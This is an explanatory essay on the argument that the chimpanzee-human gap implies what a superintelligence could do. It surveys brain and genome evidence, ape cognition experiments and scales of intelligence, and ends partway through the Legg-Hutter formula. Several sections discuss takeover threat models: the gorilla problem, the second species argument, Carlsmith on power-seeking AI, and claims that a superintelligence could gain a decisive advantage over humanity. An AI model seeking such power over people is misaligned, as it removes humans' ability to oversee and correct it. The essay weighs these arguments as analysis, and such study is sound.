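# What a mind far beyond human ability might accomplish, and how far such extrapolation can be trusted

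## What is the argument from the gap between chimpanzees and humans?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all important cognitive domains, from scientific research to persuasion. There is very little evidence about what such a mind could do, and many people start from the one large difference in ability they can observe, which is between chimpanzees and humans. The two species are closely related, yet humans have built cities and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees live in shrinking forests whose future humans decide. The argument is that if a modest change in the brain produced this difference, a further change might produce another as large.

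### Superintelligence and its three forms

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described such a mind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations). Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". His idea concerns how a mind far above the human level might come about, whereas the comparison with chimpanzees concerns what such a mind could do once it existed, even if humans had built it slowly and by hand.

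The usual definition of superintelligence today comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and excludes companies and the scientific community. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) defines it as a mind with general abilities that does far better than the best human brains "in every significant cognitive domain". The word "every" excludes Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, because it could only play chess.

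Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A competent tax accountant with this ability might finish a year's work in a morning. Each tax return would be no better than an ordinary accountant's, and a client on the telephone would seem to the accountant to take most of an hour to say one sentence.

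A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller intellects working together. Leo and Pablo report in *Collective superintelligence* that Bostrom requires the group's overall performance to vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. No existing organisation meets that test, but an aircraft manufacturer illustrates the idea on a small scale. None of its engineers could design an airliner alone, but several thousand of them can do it by dividing the work.

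A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively smarter, so it can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. Humans have a similar advantage over dogs. A dog at a railway station can see the timetable, but could not use it to find the right platform even with more time or the help of other dogs.

The forms are good at different things. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom expects the differences to matter less in the long run, since any form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others.

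The comparison with chimpanzees bears mainly on the quality form of superintelligence, which Bostrom explains by the difference between humans and other animals. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, observed that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. He concluded informally that adding more minds helps least, making them bigger or faster helps more, and designing them better helps most.

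### The steps of the argument

Few of its users set the argument out in full. Written as premises and a conclusion, it runs like this:

1. Humans and chimpanzees are biologically close.
2. Their power, in the sense of the ability to change the world as one intends, differs enormously.
3. Cognitive ability explains the difference in power.
4. Humans are not the upper limit of cognitive ability.
5. So a further step in cognitive ability could open a comparable gap in power, this time with humans on the lower side.

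Human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains, which gives some idea of what "close" means in the first premise. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in thinking comes from how the brain works rather than its size, because evolution can change an organ's size quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size were enough. Either way, ordinary mutation and selection produced the difference in roughly five million years. As for the second premise, no other species deliberately reshapes its surroundings on the scale that humans do. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the examples of Tokyo, the Large Hadron Collider and the Bingham Canyon Mine, an enormous open pit in Utah.

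The third premise concerns the cause of human dominance. In his 2009 essay, Bostrom credits it to the ingenuity of human brains, which he thinks also made complex social organisation and the build-up of technology possible. A rival explanation is that more of the credit belongs to what people pass on to one another. According to the discussion thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, Bostrom replied in his 2014 book that isolated hunter-gatherer bands have skills that cannot come from belonging to a giant collective intelligence.

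The human brain's physical limits support the fourth premise. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its cells fire at most hundreds of times a second. Carlsmith notes that other possible minds, biological or artificial, need not share all of these limits. Yudkowsky adds evidence from psychology that humans are poorly designed thinkers even within these limits. For example, most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

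The conclusion also requires a fifth premise, that the next step in intelligence would resemble the step from ape to human. The other four could all be true even if the step from ape to human was the only one with such large effects. Yudkowsky defends the fifth premise by arguing that there is no known reason for the difficulty of building better minds to rise sharply just past the human level, and that it would be odd if a species as young as ours had already crossed every important threshold.

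The argument involves three claims of different strength. The possibility claim is that minds far abler than human ones can exist. This is a strong reading of the fourth premise, since "not the upper limit" could also mean that there is only a little room above. The power claim is that such a mind would gain power over the world comparable to what humans have gained over chimpanzees. This goes further than the conclusion above, which is worded only with "could". The content claim, that we can say which particular things such a mind would achieve, is not in the five lines. Authors add it afterwards, as Bostrom did in 2009 with a list of technologies that a superintelligence could develop quickly, including molecular manufacturing, uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) and self-replicating space probes.

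A person can accept any of these and still reject the power claim. Yudkowsky describes, without endorsing it, a view he calls the "intelligence fizzle". On this view, engineers could build an artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician whom many contemporaries thought the cleverest man alive, but little would follow, because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries and millions of von Neumanns would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. That means each tenfold increase in their number would add the same fixed amount of progress. The fizzle concerns minds at the top of the human range, but the same reasoning could apply to minds above it, in which case the power claim would fail even though the possibility claim held.

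Good expected ultraintelligent machines to transform society in an unimaginable way and to design all later machines themselves, but he declined to predict how they would do it: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

How substantive the power claim is also depends on what "intelligence" means. Yudkowsky usually means "efficient cross-domain optimization", roughly the ability to steer the future towards preferred outcomes in many domains without wasting computation. (He concedes that this definition may not suit debates about the intelligence explosion.) On this definition, a more intelligent mind is better at getting its way more or less by definition, and the remaining dispute is whether anyone can build one. Carlsmith uses the word for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and remembering, and explicitly excludes success in achieving objectives. On his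 usage, whether more intelligence brings more power is a question of fact.

### Who has made the comparison, and for what purpose

Some early writers reached similar conclusions without relying on a comparison with apes. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). Good, writing in 1965, wanted an ultraintelligent machine to be built. His paper begins by claiming that the survival of man depends on building one early, then offers a theory of how the brain works that might help, and rates it more probable than not that somebody would succeed within the twentieth century. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention that man need ever make, provided that it is docile enough, a condition that many quotations omit but Gizmodo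 includes.

Later authors called Good's intelligence explosion the "technological singularity" or just "the Singularity". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, cites a 1993 work by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge as an example. Vinge was largely interested in how little anyone could foresee beyond that point.

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk tried to correct people's sense of scale by arguing that the difference in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is small on any scale that also includes chimpanzees. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* groups the chapter with Bostrom's 2014 book, as works that argue a fast leap in intelligence is possible and sketch an AI that rapidly gains a dominant position over humanity.

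By 2013 Yudkowsky was arguing more specifically against the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had modelled an economy of "ems", scanned human brains running as software, in which computer owners could copy skilled workers at will and world output would double in months. Yudkowsky thought that copying human-level minds left out the most important gains, which would come from better minds, and he used chimpanzees as evidence. He argued that any model in which ten chimpanzees could replace one human thinker had to be wrong, so the quantity of labour could not be the main factor. Hanson replied that he could leave a factor out of a model without thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better, which makes the Moon landing a poor measure of what one human brain adds.

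Bostrom's 2014 book turned the comparison into a warning. According to the summary in Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and human fate would come to depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reports that he sometimes contrasts humans and gorillas as two primate species, one dominating the planet and the other close to annihilation.

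Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named this version the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that also contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Richard Ngo's "second species argument" (2020) makes a similar point. The gorilla problem needs something like the power claim, because without it there would be nothing to worry about. It doesn't need the content claim, because the gorillas' position was precarious whether or not they could foresee logging roads and zoos.

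Carlsmith, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, cites Russell and Ngo but is more cautious, calling the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species is also limited, and intelligence may not be the best explanation for it. The most important objection, in his view, is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans will shape many parts of the process that produces advanced AI. This objection concerns whether humans would lose control of AI, not whether greater intelligence brings greater power. Carlsmith still accepts a broader premise, that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force for transforming the world, and concludes that creating agents much more intelligent than humans calls for extreme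 caution.

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues for the power claim without comparing humans with apes. It claims that the laws of physics permit geniuses that think tens of thousands of times faster than humans and can copy themselves. It adds that strong superiority on even one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated other peoples without differing significantly from them in brain size or architecture. This argument does not need the third premise, because it relies on a difference between human groups in science, technology and planning instead of a difference between species.

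### The comparison as a warning about ceilings

The comparison can also support a much weaker claim, that humans may not be the best thinkers there could be. Bostrom, quoted on organism.earth, suggests thinking of humans as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He says humans fill that niche because they got there first, not because any process adapted them to fill it well. A chimpanzee would be wrong to assume that its own abilities were the upper limit, and humans have no obvious grounds for assuming the same about theirs.

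Used this way, the comparison supports only the fourth premise. Someone who rejects the third premise because they think human power comes mostly from inherited knowledge can still accept the comparison. It also leaves open how far above the human level minds could go, and how much more power that would give them.

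## What made humans so much more powerful than chimpanzees?

The argument from chimpanzees depends on the claim that humans became so powerful because they think better. If people instead owe most of their power to knowledge inherited from earlier generations, a mind that thinks better than humans do might gain much less power than the argument implies.

### The biological difference

An adult human brain is roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's a little under 400, a ratio of about three and a half, though Yudkowsky uses four as a round number. Volume is a poor guide to ability, since an elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's, so the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted cells instead. Her method turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei, so the total can be calculated from a small sample. Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues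 used it on the brains of four men and found an average of about 86 billion neurons (*Equal Numbers of Neuronal and Nonneuronal Cells Make the Human Brain an Isometrically Scaled-Up Primate Brain*, 2009). Around 16 billion of these were in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which planning and language largely depend.

Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have about 28 billion neurons, based on a scaling rule for primates rather than a direct count. In *Cortical Cell and Neuron Density Estimates in One Chimpanzee Hemisphere* (2016), Collins and colleagues counted 3.7 billion neurons in half a cortex, or about 7.4 billion for both halves. Humans therefore have around three times as many neurons overall and a little over twice as many in the cortex. By these numbers, the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. However, neuron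 counts don't measure how the cells connect.

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the human and chimpanzee lineages separated between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* gives about 7 million. Either date allows only a few hundred thousand generations on the human side.

People often say that humans and chimpanzees differ in about 1 per cent of their DNA. That figure comes from comparing matching stretches of the two genomes and counting the single letters that differ. In 2005 the Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium put it at 1.23 per cent. The count leaves out any stretch that only one of the species has. Suppose two texts of 100,000 letters differ in 1,000 places, and somebody adds a passage of 10,000 letters to one of them. The matching parts still differ by 1 per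 cent, but about 10 per cent of the longer text now has no identical counterpart in the other, even though the addition was a single edit.

Until recently, researchers could not measure the unmatched DNA well. The first bonobo genome had more than 108,000 gaps, and *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution* explains that poor early sequences kept researchers from comparing large fractions of the great ape genomes. With nearly complete genomes for six ape species, Yoo and colleagues found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either failed to align with another or did not match it one to one. This range covers comparisons across the apes, not just between humans and chimpanzees. Gaps in these alignments affected 5 to 15 times as much sequence as single-letter changes did, partly because alignment methods struggle with repetitive DNA.

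Neither the 1 per cent nor the 12.5 per cent figure measures how differently humans and chimpanzees think. Much of the unmatched DNA is repetitive material around the middle and near the ends of chromosomes. Yoo and colleagues also estimated that slightly more than 1,000 protein-coding genes, out of some 22,000 to 24,000 in each ape, had appeared, duplicated or disappeared relative to humans. They identified several genes found only in humans, including *SRGAP2C*, that other research links to the evolution of the frontal cortex. A single gene of that kind could matter more than millions of letters of repetitive DNA. The new genomes are still consistent with the premise that the two species are biologically close.

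### What apes and children can do

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward hidden under a cup that was then moved, or using a stick to get a reward that was out of reach. The other six were social, such as following a person's gaze or copying a solution someone had just demonstrated. Children and chimpanzees each got about 68 per cent of the physical trials right, and orangutans got 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74 per cent and both kinds of ape scored between 33 and 36 per cent.

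This looks like good evidence for the cultural explanation, because the children's advantage lay in skills for learning from others. Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected in 2008 that human experimenters ran every test, so the children, unlike the apes, were dealing with their own species. Age also complicates the comparison, because a child of two and a half is nowhere near adult ability, while many of the apes were much closer to maturity.

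Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues (2014), in *Differences in the Early Cognitive Development of Children and Great Apes*, compared 48 children aged two to four with 42 chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. At two, children and apes did about equally well on physical reasoning tasks. By four, the children did better, while the apes' performance had changed little. This supports the view that humans reason better individually, though not decisively, because the older children had also spent two more years talking to adults.

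The claim that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans does not hold up. It draws on a famous experiment from Kyoto, which Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) reported in *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees*. They flashed numerals on a touchscreen, covered them with white squares, and rewarded participants for touching the squares in numerical order. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu got roughly 80 per cent of trials right, while university students got about 40 per cent. But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the Order of Briefly Presented Numerals in Humans as a Function of Practice*, trained two people on the task and found that they could match him. It is still striking that a chimpanzee could equal trained adults at anything involving numerals.

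Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages. Each stage built on the solution to the one before it and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four more had reached the middle one. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children solved the whole box within two and a half hours.

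The children also told one another what to do, copied one another's actions and gave away some of their rewards, while the animals mostly worked for themselves. Children who got more of this help tended to get further. The experiment compresses a process that takes generations in real life into an afternoon, but it shows a group of ordinary small children getting further than a group of apes because solutions spread from child to child.

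Chimpanzees may have the beginnings of cumulative culture. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate*, gave 66 chimpanzees in a Zambian sanctuary a box that released peanuts if the animal fetched a ball, held a drawer open, put the ball in and closed the drawer. None of them worked it out in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups as a demonstrator, and 14 others learned the skill, though no chimpanzee improved on it afterwards. So chimpanzees can learn a skill from others that they did not invent themselves, which many researchers had doubted.

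*Population Connectivity Shapes the Distribution and Complexity of Chimpanzee Cumulative Culture* (Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues, 2024) compared the tools used by different wild chimpanzee populations with genetic traces of past migration, to look for techniques that had improved over time. Techniques that need several tools in sequence tended to occur in populations linked by migration. This suggests that migrating females carried techniques between groups and that some of these techniques then became more elaborate. The evidence is indirect because nobody observed this happening, and even the most elaborate chimpanzee tool kit is very simple by human standards.

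### Better reasoners or better learners?

In *The Cognitive Niche*, Steven Pinker (2010) attributes humans' greater power mainly to individual reasoning. He argues that humans build mental models of cause and effect and use them to plan. A hunter can devise a trap in an afternoon, whereas the prey needs many generations to evolve a defence against it. Pinker thinks language and cooperation matter too, but that they are so useful because people have clever ideas to share.

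Chimpanzees raised among people provide some evidence that exposure to human culture is not enough to produce human abilities. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home. After several years of training, she could say about four words. Apes do much better with hand signs, often learning more than a hundred, but show little sign of grammar. These animals were surrounded by human culture and absorbed very little of it. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a thought experiment, arguing that chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years even if brain implants could transfer skills directly from one to another.

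In *The Cultural Niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue for the rival explanation, that humans live in such different habitats because they inherit local know-how that no individual could work out alone. People often don't know why a technique works, but it can still improve over generations if they copy more successful people and occasional mistakes turn out to help.

Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) uses stranded explorers to illustrate how much people depend on knowledge learned from others. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers learned that the Yandruwandha ate a fern called nardoo, and began to grind and eat it in large quantities, but they grew weaker. Burke and Wills died, while King went to live with the Yandruwandha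 and survived until a search party found him. The explorers' brains were as good as their hosts', and they had a strong incentive to think hard, but they had not copied the whole Yandruwandha method of preparing nardoo. The plant contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the full method probably removed much of the danger.

The case is good evidence against the idea that a clever person can reason a way out of an unfamiliar environment, but it is weaker as an explanation of the difference between species. A chimpanzee would not have learned from the Yandruwandha how to prepare nardoo, and King could learn it in a few weeks because he had a human brain. Someone also had to discover the method in the first place, either by insight or by a lucky accident that they were able to notice and remember.

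Both explanations can be partly right, because learning from others is something a brain does. Yudkowsky compares dividing the credit to working out how an investor with stocks and bonds made 20 per cent in a year. The more the stocks returned, the less the bonds can have contributed. He also acknowledges that there may be no fixed shares to divide, since writing would have achieved nothing without human brains, and human brains would not have built nuclear weapons without speech or writing.

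A simple calculation shows how a small difference in how well two species learn could lead to a large difference in what they end up knowing. Suppose a learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, and the skill dies out at the first failure. The skill is then passed on *p*/(1 − *p*) times on average, which is 9 times at 90 per cent accuracy, 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo draws on work by Lewis and Laland and uses the step from 90 to 95 per cent to argue that culture becomes abruptly more useful as copying errors fall. The calculation is a simplification, because real skills have many learners and don't die out at one mistake.

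### The long wait for farming and industry

People with brains about as large as ours were living in Africa around 300,000 years ago, but our species had neither farming nor industry for more than nine-tenths of its existence. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago and industry about 250 years ago.

The human brain evolved long before humans became so powerful, which is awkward for anyone who credits individual reasoning with most of that power. One reply is that the brain was still changing. *The Evolution of Modern Human Brain Shape* (Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz, 2018) concludes from the insides of fossil skulls that the brain reached its present rounded shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. That shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Yudkowsky mentions molecular evidence that human genes changed up to a hundred times faster after farming began, but adds that much of this change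 may concern things like digesting milk and wheat. There is no good evidence that a child from 20,000 years ago, brought up today, would have trouble at school.

A slow build-up of knowledge fits the delay better, though it doesn't explain everything either, because some styles of stone tool lasted for tens of thousands of years with little improvement. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) attribute the delay to the climate of the last ice age, which was dry and changeable, with too little carbon dioxide in the air for crops to grow well. Farming appeared independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years after the climate stabilized. That looks more like people responding to a new opportunity than several populations becoming clever enough at once. But someone who favors individual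 reasoning as the explanation could accept this too, and say that ice-age humans were able to invent farming but had no reason to.

The delay does show that humans developed cities and rockets while their brains hardly changed. To judge what a better brain does, it is fairer to compare chimpanzees with the foragers of 50,000 years ago. Those people controlled fire, had reached Australia by sea and lived in a far wider range of climates than any ape. Their advantage over chimpanzees was large, but far smaller than that of people today.

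### Was the leap an accident of evolution?

Even if better brains did start the process, the same might not happen with machines. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, made this argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes it at length. Evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology, science or accumulating culture. There could easily have been simple changes to a chimpanzee's brain that would have made it much better at these things, but evolution would not have favored those changes for that reason. Christiano adds that intelligence is extremely useful to human groups, but evolution acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on knowledge to the next generation.

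On this account, once selection began to favour such abilities, the easy improvements came quickly and looked like a sudden leap. AI developers, in contrast, try to make their systems useful all along, so they would take each easy improvement as it became available, and usefulness should rise fairly steadily. A machine with roughly the mental resources of a chimpanzee might also be far more useful than a chimpanzee, because its designers would have devoted those resources to useful work.

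Christiano's argument is about how abrupt the change would be, and he does not dispute that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. But his argument weakens one reason for believing that it would be. If the leap from chimpanzees to humans happened because evolution had not been selecting for something useful, it can't show that a small step in ability normally brings a huge step in power.

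Yudkowsky had already drawn a different lesson from the record of hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, in which he sees no sign that improvements became harder to find as brains got better. Homo erectus, an ancestor with a brain of intermediate size, appeared about 1.8 million years ago, and evolution did not take ten times as long to get from erectus to modern humans as it had taken to get from earlier hominids to erectus. He admits this is hard to quantify.

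Yudkowsky's argument from energy is better. The brain uses roughly 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking were no longer worth much, a mutation that allowed the same thinking with less tissue should have led to a smaller brain. Hominid brains grew, so extra thinking must have been worth the extra energy. Yudkowsky also cites a result from population genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's expected number of offspring by a small fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. If the advantage is a hundred times smaller, the chance is 0.06 per cent and the time is about 87,500 generations. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen that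 far, the evolution of the brain would have almost stopped.

Yudkowsky accepts much of Christiano's description of the past. He thinks selection on hominid brains almost certainly intensified, because people compete with each other largely with their wits. But in a 2021 debate with Christiano, he objected to Christiano's inference from it. Evolution selected human ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power stations. So at least one small change to an ape's brain brings ability in many unrelated fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for at the time. An AI project might come across a similar change even if its earlier systems had less than a tenth of the new one's effect on the world.

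The fossil record can't settle this disagreement. Yudkowsky's calculations measure benefits in surviving offspring, which Christiano argues are different from technological power. A mutation could have spread because it helped people win arguments or attract mates. But Christiano's argument depends on developers noticing every simple and powerful improvement more or less as soon as they could use it, and human evolution doesn't show that they would.

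Ngo examines that assumption and is unconvinced. He divides human intelligence into general cognitive skills such as memory, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are quite good at all of these except the cultural skills. He notes that no other animal has anything like a simple language, not even parrots, which can pronounce words perfectly well. He gives a 45 per cent chance that the main reason other animals lack cultural skills is that evolution did not select for them directly, which is the explanation Christiano needs. Selection might not favour language, for example, because it is no use to the first individual who has it and because listeners need some reason to trust a speaker. Ngo gives a 40 per cent chance that the main reason is that cultural skills are of little use until an animal is already clever enough,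 and 15 per cent that they are too complex for other animals to acquire.

Ngo suspects that people who had never seen an example of cultural learning would not have predicted that it could bring huge gains in chimpanzees. AI researchers have overlooked important ideas before, as when many of them dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons*. Developers also rely on automatic training, whose results they understand poorly, so they could miss a simple improvement as evolution did. Ngo puts the chance that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems at only 30 per cent, though he calls his percentages very rough.

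A later dispute concerns how unusual human culture was. Quintin Pope, in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. ("Sharp left turn" means a sudden jump in an AI's abilities.) Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Humans began to pass on what they learned, and their knowledge grew rapidly. Pope doesn't see this as evidence of a general tendency towards sudden jumps. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that many animals have found ways to pass things on outside their genes, such as beaver dams. If any species could have made the leap by getting round the limits of genetic inheritance, it is odd that only humans did. This is a fair objection to Pope's confidence, though a beaver dam passes on far less than a language does, and the calculation about copying suggests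 that a small difference in accuracy could account for the rest.

### What this means for a machine that has read everything

AI systems can learn from most of what people have written. If the cultural explanation is right, a system that had learned all of it would already have much of what separates a modern engineer from a stranded explorer, and in far more subjects than one engineer could study. But humanity as a whole has the same knowledge. To go further, the system would have to add to it, and culture has grown largely by people trying things and keeping what worked. Culture also includes knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as how to prepare nardoo, which the Yandruwandha taught by showing people.

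The cultural explanation is still not necessarily reassuring. Computers can copy files with almost no errors, so if a learned skill can be stored as a file, one machine's discovery could reach thousands of others the same day. Humans take years to teach children what their parents know, and some of it is lost. A large population of machines could therefore accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, even if each one reasoned only as well as a human, at least in fields where they could test ideas quickly. This would be what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence.

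If individual reasoning explains most of the human advantage over chimpanzees, then access to accumulated knowledge matters less than the ability to reason about it. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson used existing research to propose fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers. One set of medical papers described how fish oil affects the blood, and another described the blood problems in Raynaud's disease, but the two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson read both and based his proposal entirely on published findings. A better reasoner that remembered the whole scientific literature might find a great many connections like this, including some that no human reader would recognise even with the papers side by side. People would still have to test these ideas, in Swanson's case by giving fish oil to patients.

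## Can intelligence be put on one scale and the line extended?

The argument from chimpanzees treats whatever made humans so powerful as a step along a line. Chimpanzees are at one point, humans are further along, and a superintelligence would be further still and correspondingly more powerful. Extending the line requires a quantity with units, more than one or two measurements, and some knowledge of the curve the measurements follow.

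A child's height meets all of these conditions. Suppose a girl is 102 centimetres tall at four and 138 at ten, so she has grown six centimetres a year. A straight line through those measurements would make her more than three metres tall at forty. People know this forecast is wrong because billions of others have already grown up, and all of them stopped growing around the end of their teens. Nobody has seen a mind grow far past the human level in everything that matters, so people have no similar record to use in correcting a bad forecast about intelligence.

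### Rankings and distances

People who build AI often write as though intelligence were a quantity. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. It also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared successive models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high-schooler, and extended the trend to predict human-level AI by 2027.

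Brock's objection comes from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that a true quantity has amounts that can be added together. Two one-metre rods laid end to end, for example, are as long as a two-metre rod. Numbers can also record only a ranking, as on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. Corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. Someone who knew only the Mohs numbers would think the two steps were equal.

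IQ is also a ranking. Test designers give the questions to a large sample of people, set the average result to 100, and scale the rest so that one standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary) equals 15 points. A score of 130 means a person did better than about 98 per cent of the population. Roughly one person in eight billion would reach 195, so that would be the score of the best test-taker alive.

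An IQ of 10,000 would be 660 standard deviations above the average. On the bell curve that defines the scores, the proportion of people who reach that level is one in a number with more than 94,000 digits, so no population could ever be large enough for the score to describe someone's place in it. A machine that answered every question correctly would get the test's highest score, which is often about 160.

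Less extreme numbers have the same problem. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2017) mentions a calculation by Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average. Alexander puts this at an IQ of about 1,000, though at 15 points per standard deviation it would be 1,600. Hsu's method adds up the small effects of a great many genes, which may be a sensible way to count them, but the result doesn't show what such a person could do.

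### What an Elo rating measures

Chess players have a better scale, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. It gives each player a rating and uses the difference between two ratings to predict their results. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 10⁻¹, or 0.1, so A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A lead of 800 points raises it to about 0.99. Each further 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. A 400-point gap therefore predicts the same expected scores for two beginners as for two grandmasters, so Elo measures distance in a way that IQ does not.

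But only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change none of the predictions, so a player rated 2,800 is not twice as good as one rated 1,400. A rating also applies only to one game and to the players who have been measured against each other, directly or through shared opponents. We can't tell from a player's chess rating how well they play Go, and chimpanzees have no chess rating because they don't play chess.

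Elo's distances are not perfectly reliable even within a single game. The formula assumes that differences in strength add up, so A's results against B and B's results against C should predict A's results against C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, show that this can put players in the wrong order. Suppose A beats both B and C 55 per cent of the time, and B beats C 95 per cent of the time. A is the strongest player, with an advantage over both others, but if all three play each other equally often, B wins more games in total and Elo ranks B first. In the computer game StarCraft II there may be no correct order, because one strategy can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first.

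### A measure for every task at once

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure that would apply to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which chooses an action after each thing it observes.
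- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment.
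- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit one about one in a million.

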